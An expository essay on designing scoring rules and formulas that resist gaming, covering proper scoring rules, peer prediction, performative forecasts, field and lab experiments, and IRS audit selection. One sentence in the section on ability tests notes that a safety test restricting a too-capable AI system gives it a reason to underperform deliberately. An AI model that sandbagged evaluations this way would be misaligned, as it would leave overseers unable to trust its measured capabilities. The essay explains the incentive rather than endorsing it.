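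Experts have often adopted formulas that reward dishonesty. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) discuss a criterion that statisticians use to choose between models. It adds the squared error of the forecast to the variance that the forecaster reports, so she does best to report zero variance. They also warn about skill scores, which meteorologists use to compare a forecaster's penalty with that of a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain. Suppose it rains on 20% of days and the measurer divides the forecaster's quadratic penalty for a single day by the reference penalty. The reference penalty is 0.64 on a wet day and 0.04 on a dry one, so her errors on dry days count 16 times as much. If she believes that the chance of rain is 50%, she does best to report about 6%. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from such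 hedging becomes negligible when the measurer averages over many forecasts before dividing.

Even a proper rule can fail if the measurer applies it to the wrong kind of answer. The organisers of a 2005 forecasting challenge used the logarithmic rule to grade probability curves for quantities that could take only certain values. This gave contestants a reason to put artificially tall spikes on those values. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the problem disappears if contestants have to assign probabilities directly to the possible values.

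### How to construct a proper rule

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and they all have the same structure. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces this result to work by McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a general version. Let *G*(*p*) be the score that an honest forecaster with belief *p* expects, where a higher score is better. A rule for yes-or-no events is strictly proper, meaning that honesty is better than every alternative, if and only if *G* curves upwards like a bowl and the scores are

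*S*(*q*, yes) = *G*(*q*) + (1 − *q*)*G*′(*q*) and *S*(*q*, no) = *G*(*q*) − *qG*′(*q*).

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains this with a picture of a bowl-shaped curve, the graph of a function *G*. By reporting *q*, the forecaster chooses the straight line that touches the bowl at *q*. She receives the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't, so her expected score is the line's height at her true belief *p*. Each line lies below the bowl except where it touches it, so the highest line at *p* is the one that touches the bowl there, which she gets by reporting *p*. The quadratic rule comes from *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), and the logarithmic rule from *G*(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

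A measurer can penalize lies more heavily at some probabilities than at others by making the rule's bowl-shaped curve bend more sharply there. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 how to choose those probabilities by considering who will use the forecast. One person might carry an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 30%, while another cancels a picnic if it is above 75%. The quadratic rule gives equal weight to every such threshold. A forecaster who says 0.7 instead of 0.8 misleads only people whose threshold lies between the two, and for them the decision was close anyway. The rule penalizes small lies only lightly partly because they do little harm. If most users act at the same threshold, even a small lie can mislead nearly all of them, so the measurer should choose a rule that bends more sharply at that threshold.

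### The revelation principle

The revelation principle, a well-known theorem in economics, seems to imply something similar for every kind of measurement. Allan Gibbard proved one form of it in 1973, and Roger Myerson and others later extended it. According to the theorem, for any procedure in which subjects respond in their own best interest, the measurer could get the same results by asking them directly for their private information, under rules that make honesty their best policy.

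An auction shows why. Suppose two bidders each value a painting at somewhere between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid. Each does best to bid half her value if the other does the same, so a bidder who values the painting at $80 bids $40. The auctioneer could instead ask for her value and promise to bid half of it on her behalf. If she tells the truth, the auctioneer makes the bid she would have chosen. If she claims a value of $60, the auctioneer bids $30, which she could have done herself and didn't want to. She therefore has no reason to lie. (The second-price auction is more robust, because honesty is best there even if the other bidder behaves foolishly.)

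The principle guarantees honesty but not accuracy. A lender could make applicants honest about their chances of repaying by ignoring what they say, but it would learn nothing it could use. The measurer can still keep information of its own secret, as the bank regulator in Leitner and Williams's model did with its estimate, as long as subjects understand the procedure. Subjects must also be able to trust the measurer not to misuse what they reveal, as in the second-price auction.

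The argument also assumes that subjects can send any message equally easily, which is true of stating a belief but not of producing evidence. The lender described earlier made no errors with a published cutoff of 2, because applicants would raise their scores by up to 2 and only those above 0 were qualified. By the logic of the revelation principle, the lender could instead ask for true scores and add the 2 points itself, which amounts to accepting everyone above 0. But then an applicant at −1 would raise her score by 1 and get a loan. She hadn't tried to reach the cutoff of 2 because she would have had to raise her score by 3, which was more than she was willing to do.

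If every extra point is equally hard to gain, the most accurate formula that gives nobody a reason to change their score is a lottery in which the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0% at a score of −1 to 100% at a score of 1. It gets about 18% of applicants wrong, while the cutoff of 2 gets none wrong.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont explained in 1986 that the principle still holds under such limits on lying if, whenever Ann can pass for Bob and Bob can pass for Carol, Ann can also pass for Carol. In the lending example, someone at −1 can pass for someone at 1, and someone at 1 can pass for someone at 2, but someone at −1 can't pass for someone at 2. The lender's accurate formula depends on that last limit.

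### When nobody can check the answer

Proper scoring rules need an outcome to compare with the forecast. A restaurant guide that asks guests whether they had a good meal has no such outcome, since only the guest knows the answer. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed peer prediction, which treats one guest's report as a forecast of another's.

This example adapts one from Miller and colleagues' 2004 working paper to restaurants. Suppose half of all restaurants are good and half are mediocre. A guest has a good meal 85% of the time at a good restaurant and 45% of the time at a mediocre one. If a restaurant guide simply paid guests for agreeing with each other, a guest who had a bad meal would lie. Her bad meal makes it more likely that the restaurant is mediocre, but she still sees a 54% chance that the next guest had a good meal, so reporting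 "good" is more likely to produce a match.

Under peer prediction, the guide converts each report into a probability that the next guest will say "good" and grades that probability with a proper scoring rule. A report of "bad" becomes 54%, and a report of "good" becomes 71%. A guest who had a bad meal believes the probability is 54%. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects a score of 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69 for the truth and 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75 for the lie. She doesn't have to do this calculation, but she has to trust the guide to do it correctly.

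She also has to expect the other guest to be honest. Peer prediction makes honesty only an equilibrium, meaning it is best as long as others are honest too, whereas a weather forecaster does best to tell the truth whatever anyone else does. The guide also needs the probabilities, which it might estimate from past ratings. A guest who knows something that the guide's probabilities leave out may still want to lie. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a grant panel who can also tell what computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the measurer asks only for her own opinion and compares it with a computer scientist's, she may report an opinion closer to theirs.

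Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) does not require the measurer to know the probabilities. It asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares, so answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted score higher. The method scores the predictions with a proper scoring rule.

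Suppose the restaurant is mediocre and many guests answer honestly. 55% say "bad", but the average prediction for "bad" is only about 37.5%, because the guests who had good meals expect fewer bad ones. "Bad" therefore scores ln(0.55/0.375) = 0.38, while "good" scores −0.30. At a good restaurant, the signs would be reversed. A guest who has had a bad meal thinks there is a 79% chance that the restaurant is mediocre, so her expected score is about 0.15 for saying "bad" and about −0.19 for saying "good". The method works because people who have had an experience think it more common than others do. It needs many respondents who start from the same assumptions about restaurants in general.

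### Agreeing on an empty answer

The main objection to peer prediction is that guests can score higher by ignoring their meals, and anyone who knows the method can work this out. If everyone always says "good", each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, while honest guests average about −0.63. Nobody gains by switching, because a lone guest who said "bad" would score about −0.62.

Miller and colleagues suggest deducting from each guest's payment the score of another guest, one whose score the first guest can't influence. The payments then add up to zero, so guests can't all earn more by colluding. But guests may still prefer to say "good" without thinking, even if it pays no better, because it saves them the effort of judging the meal. Miller and colleagues also suggest choosing the comparison guest at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and hiring an outside expert when they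 appear.

The Bayesian truth serum gives no bonus for such an agreement. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100% and the bonus is ln 1 = 0. Honest guests in the restaurant example earn an average bonus of about 0.08. They lose some of this because their predictions are imperfect, but they still score higher than they would under the agreement if the measurer gives the predictions less weight than the answers.

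In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published another fix, for people who rate many similar items. Two guests each earn 1 point if they give the same restaurant the same rating, and lose 1 point if one guest's rating of a second restaurant matches the other guest's rating of a third. Guests who always say "good" match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Honest guests match 62.5% of the time on the same restaurant and 54.5% of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.08 points on average.

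But guests who can coordinate could earn more by agreeing to say "good" whenever a restaurant's name begins with a letter from A to M and "bad" otherwise. If A to M covers half of all restaurants, the guests will always agree about the same restaurant and agree half the time about different ones. This earns them 0.5, about six times as much as honesty. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown made this kind of objection in 2016 and argued that a measurer who can check some answers should pay people according to those checks alone. Random checks by a trusted expert provide an outcome that the guests don't control, which peer prediction lacks.

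### Outside stakes

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best way to earn a good score, but the forecaster may care about more than her score. Suppose the measurer charges her $100 times the quadratic penalty, and an umbrella seller pays her 20 cents for every percentage point she adds to the chance of rain. If she believes the chance is 0.8, reporting 0.9 earns her $2 from the seller and costs her an extra $1 in penalties on average. If she believes the chance is *p*, the measurer charges *k* times the penalty, and the seller would pay *g* for raising the report from 0 to 1, she does best to report *p* + *g*/(2*k*), as long as this is no more than 1. Multiplying the penalty by ten reduces her lie from 0.1 to 0.01, but no multiple removes it entirely, because a small enough lie always costs her less than the seller pays for it.

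The measurer can do better by offering only a few possible answers. A guest who must choose between "good" and "bad" can't tell a small lie. Miller and colleagues show that a large enough payment for accuracy then outweighs any outside stake of known size. But in the restaurant example, an honest "bad" and a false "good" differ so little in score that the guide would have to pay well over $100 per point to outweigh a $10 bribe.

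The measurer can also create such stakes by accident. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that the chance of rain is 0.8, and a contest gives a prize to the one with the best score for that day. If 99 of them say 0.8 and one says 1, she has an 80% chance of winning outright, whereas saying 0.8 would tie her with everyone else. Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2018 to award the prize by lottery instead, with better scores giving a better chance of winning. Forecasters who dislike risk will shift their reports towards 0.5 if their pay depends directly on the quadratic rule, because the score at 0.5 is the same whatever happens. Miller and colleagues note that paying them in lottery tickets for a fixed prize removes this motive in theory.

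Forecasters with different beliefs can also exploit the quadratic rule together. Suppose one puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and the other at 0.8, and they agree to both report 0.7. If it rains, their combined penalty is 0.18 instead of the 0.20 they would have received for honest reports. If it stays dry, it is 0.98 instead of 1.00. Either way they reduce their combined penalty by 0.02, a gain they can split, and the measurer never learns that they disagreed.

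### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In his 1956 work on scoring forecasts, McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows what can go wrong without this assumption. In one example, a newspaper forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper says *q*, the actual chance becomes *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9). Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% therefore each produce exactly the chance they state.

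Under the quadratic rule, the newspaper expects a penalty of 0.09 if it says 10% or 90%, and 0.24 if it says 60%. If it says that a run is certain, the actual chance becomes 94.6% and the expected penalty is 0.054, the lowest for any forecast. A newspaper that cares only about its score will therefore announce that a run is certain and very probably cause one, even though a forecast of 10% would have been accurate.

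This happens because the rule rewards predictability as well as honesty. The expected penalty includes *p*(1 − *p*), which the weather forecaster couldn't change but the newspaper can. A small lie by itself adds almost nothing to the expected penalty, while the benefit of making the outcome more predictable can grow in proportion to the lie. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some such cases, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5–10% were common. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, they can design rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also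 found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with yes-or-no forecasts.

Sometimes no honest forecast exists. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever forecasters say that a large Covid outbreak is more likely than not. If distancing always prevents the outbreak, and the outbreak always happens without distancing, every forecast is wrong. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving two forecasts, one with distancing and one without, because the government's choice doesn't affect whether either is correct.

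But these conditional forecasts are hard to grade, because the measurer only sees what happens under the policy the government chooses. Suppose the true chance of an outbreak is 40% with distancing and 90% without it. An honest forecaster leads the government to choose distancing, and expects a quadratic penalty of 0.24. If she instead says the chance is 95% with distancing, the government will do nothing. She then expects a penalty of only 0.09, because the measurer can grade only her honest forecast of 90% without distancing.

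Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a small proper score added. The other is to grade her only on an estimate of (*q* − *p*)², so that she gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable. If the same situation occurs twice independently, with outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂, the product (*q* − *y*₁)(*q* − *y*₂) equals (*q* − *p*)² on average. This could work for a forecast that applies separately to many similar towns, but a newspaper that predicts a run on a single bank gets only one outcome.

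### Tests of what people can do

In a test of ability, unlike a forecast, the subject can always do worse than she is able to, but usually can't do better. Under golf's handicap system, for example, a player with poor past scores gets a larger allowance in later competitions, so she may gain by playing badly in ordinary rounds. No way of adding up her strokes will show how well she could have played.

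Lies of this kind meet Green and Laffont's condition, because a strong player who can pass for an average one can also pass for a weak one. The revelation principle therefore applies if playing badly takes at least as much effort as playing well. But the measurer has few rules to choose from, because subjects will show their full ability only if a better result never leaves them worse off, counting what they gain or lose outside the test. A handicap can't meet this requirement, because its purpose is to help weaker players. Neither can an exam that places weak pupils in smaller classes, or a safety test that restricts the use of an AI system if it proves too capable. Such tests give subjects a reason to underperform deliberately, and publishing the scoring formula doesn't remove it.

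## Experiments that tell people how they are scored

In theory, proper scoring rules and formulas designed to withstand gaming work because people respond to them in their own best interest. Researchers can test whether people do this by giving randomly chosen groups different amounts of information about the same scoring method. In the best-known such experiment, people who saw exactly how a procedure designed to reward honesty would pay them were less truthful than people who were told only that honesty paid.

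### Reporting a probability that everyone knows

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) gave students at the University of Pittsburgh ten rounds of a very easy task. In each round, the experimenters picked a red or a blue urn at random, told the student the chance that it was red (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%), and asked her to report that chance. The correct answer was on her screen, so the experimenters could count every false report. Nobody can do this with a rain forecast, because only the forecaster knows what she believes.

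The experiment used a version of the quadratic rule that sets a student's chance of winning a prize instead of an amount of money. A student who reports a probability *q* for red wins $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn is red and 1 − *q*² if it is blue. The table shows her chances when the true probability is 80%.

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
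|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% (the truth) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Since the prize is fixed, even students who dislike risk should have no motive to shift their reports towards 50%.

The experimenters told every student that reporting her most accurate guess would give her the best chance of winning. One group of about 60 was also told how the payment rule worked, saw the two chances of winning for any report they considered, and learned after each round what chance they had earned. A second group had all this and a calculator that worked out the overall chance. A third group received no figures. They could ask for the details at the end of the session, but only one of the 60 did.

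| What students received | False reports | False reports when the chance was 50% | False reports when it was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full figures | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Full figures and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% |

The figures made students much less truthful. Half of those without figures reported the stated chance in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those with full figures. Few of the false reports were accidental, since they missed the stated chance by 17 percentage points on average. The calculator seemed to help, but its effect on the overall rate of truthful reporting was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13).

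### Why the figures misled people

Danz and colleagues think that the figures tempted students to misreport. A student who reports 70% instead of 80% reduces her chance of winning by 5 points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 points if the urn is blue. This looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. Other students seem to have wanted the same chance whichever urn came up. Some wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize either way. That is no safer than an 84% chance of the same prize, but it may feel safer. The experimenters measured students' attitudes to risk separately, and these did not predict who would misreport.

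About 38% of the false reports on uneven chances would probably have happened anyway, since students who weren't given figures made them too. Danz and colleagues attribute another 25% to students' failure to combine the two chances, because the calculator removed about that many. They attribute the other 37% to something else about the payments. This division is rough because it assumes that everyone with a calculator used and understood it, yet students in that group who did better on a short test of careful reasoning made fewer false reports.

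In another treatment, the experimenters dropped the question about beliefs and let people choose between the pairs of chances. Most people did not choose the pair with the best overall chance, and tended to pick a more even one. The payments alone were therefore enough to produce the error.

Students also lost very little by misreporting. Reporting 70% instead of an honest 80% lowered the chance of winning $8 by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. The experimenters paid for only 2 of each student's 30 guesses, so the expected cost was about half a cent.

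By misreporting, the students lowered their own chances of winning, so they were making a mistake rather than trying to exploit the rule. Hiding the figures protected the measurer from such mistakes. It worked because the students believed the claim that honesty was in their interest, and because the claim was true.

The protection did not last once students could see their own scores. In another treatment, 60 students started without figures but learned after each round the chance of winning that each guess had earned. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two, and reached the level of the group with full figures within four rounds. Danz and colleagues see this as the same pull towards 50%, but their data support that only weakly. In the last two rounds, 8.7% of reports on uneven chances moved towards 50%, while 27.5% moved towards the nearer extreme.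 A student who had reported 80% and then learned that the urn was red may have wrongly concluded from that single outcome that she should have reported a higher chance.

The effect also appeared in harder tasks but was smaller. After the first guess, students saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and had to revise their estimates. Among students given full figures, 33% of the revised reports were more than 15 points from the correct answer, compared with 25–28% in most other groups.

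Errors of this kind can change the conclusion of a study. In 2007, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men chose to compete in a tournament more often than women of equal ability, partly because the men were more confident. Danz and colleagues repeated the experiment online and asked participants how likely they were to finish in each place. They found the same gap in confidence when participants did not see the payment figures, but no gap when they did. Confidence also no longer helped explain who competed once participants saw the figures.

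Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original laboratory data and confirmed the bias towards 50%. Their reanalysis makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it can't show whether other people would behave the same way. The best evidence on that is *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a review of many experiments by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, who also wrote the original paper. They concluded that the most popular ways of paying people for their beliefs discourage truthful answers.

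### Ranking choices honestly

People make similar mistakes in procedures that assign them to schools, courses or jobs. In the simplest of these, each person submits a ranked list and a computer puts everyone in random order. It then gives each person in turn the highest item on her list that is still available. Her list can't change her place in the order or what earlier people took, so an honest list is best whatever the others do.

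Shengwu Li tested this procedure with cash prizes of up to $1.25 in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). Participants knew what each prize was worth, so they only had to list the amounts from highest to lowest. Even so, about 36% of games ended differently than they would have with honest lists. When participants instead took turns picking from the remaining prizes, this happened in only about 7% of games.

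Both versions give the same result when everyone acts in their own interest. But a person who writes a list has to imagine situations that may never arise, while a person who picks in turn can take the best prize in front of her. Li calls a procedure obviously strategy-proof if the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of lying, judged from the point where the two first lead to different actions. The second-price auction doesn't meet this standard, because a bidder who values a painting at $100 may win nothing by bidding $100, while a bid of $120 may win it for $10. She has to work out that bidding $100 would also have won it for $10.

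An auction in which the price rises until only one bidder is left does meet Li's standard, since a bidder only has to decide whether the current price is worth paying. In 1987, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found that laboratory bidders in second-price auctions tended to bid more than their value, while those in rising-price auctions soon learned to stop at it. A measurer can therefore prevent many errors by changing how subjects give their answers, without hiding anything.

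Larger stakes don't eliminate these errors. In *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (2021), Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied admissions to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel. Applicants could list the same programme separately with and without a scholarship, and the organisers had advised them to be truthful. The scholarship had no conditions. About a fifth of the applicants whose lists allowed a check either ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one. Misreporting was more common among weaker applicants, who were unlikely to get a scholarship, so many of them probably lost nothing by it.

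Experience doesn't eliminate misreporting either. Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek tested 1,714 medical students in 2018, just after they had gone through the real procedure that assigns new American doctors to hospitals. In a simplified version with money at stake, 23% misreported their preferences. The revelation principle depends on subjects following their best policy, but many of these students did not, although they knew the rules.

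### Paying people to look rich in Kenya

Loan applicants differ from the students in Pittsburgh because they can gain by misleading the lender. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*) ran the field experiment in Kenya to test whether a formula could allow for such deception. They had 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi install an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they used the app to offer participants up to 1,000 shillings a week, about $10, for being classified as, say, a high earner or an intelligent person.

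The researchers first estimated how easily people could fake each feature. In some weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed their normal behaviour. In others, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour at a random rate, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by *d* units costs a person ½*cd*², so someone who earns *β* per unit does best to change it by *β*/*c*. They estimated *c* at about 0.035 cents for outgoing texts and 0.48 cents for outgoing calls. If paid half a cent for each, a person would therefore send about 14 extra texts a week but make only one extra call.

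They also estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change a behaviour as someone at the 10th. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a lender can't correct for such differences.

The researchers built two formulas for each characteristic, with at most three features in each. The ordinary formula predicted the characteristic from normal behaviour. The robust formula minimised the squared error that would remain after people had responded to it. For income, the ordinary formula added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and 0.07 cents for each incoming text, and deducted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The robust formula added 0.54 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.11 cents for each outgoing text. In place of incoming texts, it used texts sent or received in the evening, which are harder to fake, and deducted 0.12 cents for each. The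 researchers estimated that the ordinary formula's deduction for outgoing texts would lead a typical person to send 11 fewer texts a week, compared with about 3 fewer under the robust formula's smaller deduction.

In the final weeks, the researchers randomly assigned participants a characteristic, a formula and a level of disclosure. Some people learned only which characteristic the app was meant to detect. Others also saw the exact formula in plain words and could move sliders to calculate what they would earn. The table gives the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics, averaged over all characteristics tested.

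| Formula | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

Björkegren and colleagues give the second increase as 9.3%, because they compare the disclosed robust formula with the hidden ordinary one. That is the loss a lender would face if it replaced a typical secret formula with one designed to be public. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 4.2 points for the 9.3% and 5.9 points for the 23%. They have also changed as the researchers revised their analysis. The 2020 version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, put the losses at 23% and about 8%, while *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) put them at 17% and 6%. In every version, the robust formula removes more than half of the loss from disclosure.

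### How the results compare with the models

Participants who couldn't see the formula were bad at guessing what it rewarded. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% when the formula was public. People trying to look like high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, although these two estimates are too imprecise to rely on.

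Ghalme and colleagues showed that secrecy can greatly increase a classifier's errors if people guess wrong about the hidden rule. In Kenya, wrong guesses did little damage. The ordinary formula's error was only about 3% higher under secrecy than in the weeks when nobody had a reason to game it. Both formulas made larger errors when public, so the "price of opacity" was negative. One likely reason is that payments in Kenya rose smoothly with each behaviour, so a participant who guessed slightly wrong received slightly less money. The app had no cutoff that a crowd of people could narrowly miss. Many real lenders do have one, and the Kenyan results don't rule out large errors for them.

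The researchers' model also overestimated the ordinary formula's error when public, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the public robust formula was close, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. People responded to a formula with several parts much less than their reactions to single payments had suggested. A lender that used the same method to decide whether to publish an ordinary formula would have greatly overestimated the risk.

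Two features of the experiment make its percentages hard to apply elsewhere. First, phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, so for those characteristics a formula that paid everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate. Much of the extra error after disclosure must therefore have come from payments that changed as people gamed the formula, with little coming from the loss of good information. A lender whose formula predicts repayment well has more useful information to lose. Second, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favoured characteristics for which the two formulas differed clearly, a criterion that was not in their original plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select cases where formulas are more sensitive to gaming than usual.

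The study also tested two simpler ways to make a formula safe to publish. One is to drop every feature that is easy to fake. In simulations, this sometimes predicted less accurately than keeping such features at a lower weight. The other is to ask people how much others would change each behaviour if paid to do so, instead of running months of experiments. The answers of 171 people had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty of changing each behaviour. Even so, in simulations where both formulas were public, one based on these answers predicted income much better than the ordinary one and intelligence about as well.

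### Announcing how audits work

Laboratory tax experiments involve a different kind of secret. Participants receive an income, decide how much of it to report and pay tax on the amount they report. The experimenters audit some participants and fine any they catch under-reporting. Participants keep what is left, so evasion can earn them real money.

In 1992, James Alm, Betty Jackson and Michael McKee left some participants unsure about the tax rate, the fine or the chance of an audit. This uncertainty increased compliance when the participants got nothing in return for their taxes, but reduced it when the taxes paid for something that benefited the whole group. Models of deliberate vagueness such as Lazear's leave out this reduction because the people in them care only about their own rewards and effort.

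In *Getting the Word Out* (2009), the same three researchers looked more closely at announcements. They varied whether participants knew the audit rate before filing, and what they heard afterwards, from the agency or from one another, about the number and results of audits. The effect of the later news depended on whether participants had known the rate in advance. Alm and colleagues concluded that a tax agency would benefit from credibly announcing its audit rate beforehand and publicising how many audits it carried out in the previous period.

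This advice is compatible with Lazear's case for hidden patrols, because the drivers in his example know how many miles the police cover but not which ones. If a tax agency says nothing about its audit rate, taxpayers have to guess it, and those who guess too low will evade more.

Fangfang Tan and Andrew Yim showed that a tax agency can use uncertainty to deter evasion even when its audit rule is public. In *Can Strategic Uncertainty Help Deter Tax Evasion?* (2014), they compared a fixed chance of an audit with a rule that announces only the maximum number of audits. Suppose ten taxpayers could each claim a low income, and the agency will audit at most two of those who do. If only two make the claim, both will be audited, but if all ten do, each has a 20% chance. Taxpayers who know this rule still don't know their own risk, because it depends on what the others do. They found that the rule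 produced more compliance than a fixed chance when this uncertainty was high, and about the same when it was low, as their model had predicted.

This kind of rule is weaker if taxpayers can coordinate. Alm and McKee (2004) studied a related rule, under which the agency picks returns that fall well below the average for similar taxpayers. If everyone reports nothing, no return stands out. Participants had trouble reaching this outcome on their own, but did much better when they could talk to one another.

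### Small stakes, short sessions and students

Most of these experiments took place in university laboratories over an hour or two. The sessions in Pittsburgh lasted 71 minutes on average and paid students about $20, including $8 for turning up. A student with half a cent at risk had little reason to study the payment rule, and some of the false reports would probably disappear if mistakes cost more. But larger payments would not make the rule easier to understand, and the Israeli applicants had far more at stake. Testing students may also make truthful procedures look better than they are. In studies of matching, people with lower cognitive ability misreport more often, so the general public might make more mistakes than undergraduates.

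The Kenyan study comes closer to real conditions. It did not use a student sample, and the average payout in the final phase was around $4 a week, close to the typical phone-based loan of $4.80 at the time. But participants had a different motive to game the scoring than borrowers do, because they could keep the money, while a borrower has to repay it but may gain access to larger loans for years.

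Time probably matters more than the size of the payments. The final phase of the Kenyan experiment lasted about two months, and the characteristic the app was trying to detect kept changing, so participants had little chance to work out a hidden formula. Nobody had time to start a business selling advice about it. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who had more time. He used 30 SIM cards to study an African phone-based lender's decisions for several months until he had worked out its secret formula, then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared.

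## Tax audits and bank stress tests

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has kept its formula for choosing tax audits secret for decades, whereas the longest experiment on hidden formulas lasted a few months. The Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, also kept much of its stress-test models secret until it published them in October 2025. Neither agency set out to test the effects of secrecy, so the evidence comes from court files, inspections and officials' arguments.

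### How the IRS scores a tax return

The IRS can audit only a small share of returns. In the 1986 fiscal year, it received about 102.2 million individual returns and audited about 1.1 million. *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*, Hiniker's account from inside the agency, explains how the IRS came to choose returns by formula. Before 1960, staff read returns and picked the ones that looked wrong. Computers then applied the staff's criteria to every return, but flagged far more than the agency could audit. The next method ranked returns by how many criteria they met, which treated every criterion as equally important and ignored any overlap between them.

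The discriminant function, or DIF, replaced this count with a weighted score. Its data came from the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, which audited a random sample of individual taxpayers in depth every three years. Analysts divided taxpayers into classes by income and by whether they had a farm or other business, and built a separate formula for each class. Within a class, they compared returns where the audit had changed the tax a lot with those where it had changed the tax little or not at all. The table shows Hiniker's invented example for one line of the return.

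| Amount reported | Share of returns with a large change | Share of returns with little or no change | Ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0–100 | 10% | 6% | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| $101–200 | 25% | 15% | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| $201–225 | 20% | 8% | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| $226–250 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $251–300 | 20% | 25% | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| $301–375 | 10% | 21% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| $376–450 | 4% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
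| $451 and over | 1% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The points are the ratio multiplied by a weight for the line, here 2.0. The weights are set so that two lines carrying the same information don't count twice. Analysts dropped the least useful lines one at a time until dropping another would have made the formula noticeably worse, which usually left 10 to 15 lines. A return's score is the sum of its points. IRS staff then review the highest-scoring returns and decide which to audit and what to question.

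Statisticians designed discriminant functions to sort cases into two groups, but the IRS wanted to rank tax returns, and only the top of the ranking mattered. Analysts therefore discarded the returns whose first score fell below a cutoff, set somewhere between the 40th and 60th percentiles, and fitted a second formula to the rest. This made the ranking of the highest scores about 10–15% more accurate.

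The formula also reflects a judgment about fairness. Analysts at first left out taxpayers whose audits had reduced their tax, because these returns had no common pattern and were spread across the range of scores. The agency's administrators later found this politically unacceptable, and analysts had to treat a reduction like an increase of the same size. Hiniker expected the change to make the formula somewhat less accurate.

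### Why the random audits could be public

If the IRS audited only the returns that its formula picked, it would learn nothing about those that scored low. A new kind of evasion that the formula missed could spread for years. Random audits also cover low-scoring returns, and the agency could publish how it draws the sample without helping anyone avoid being selected.

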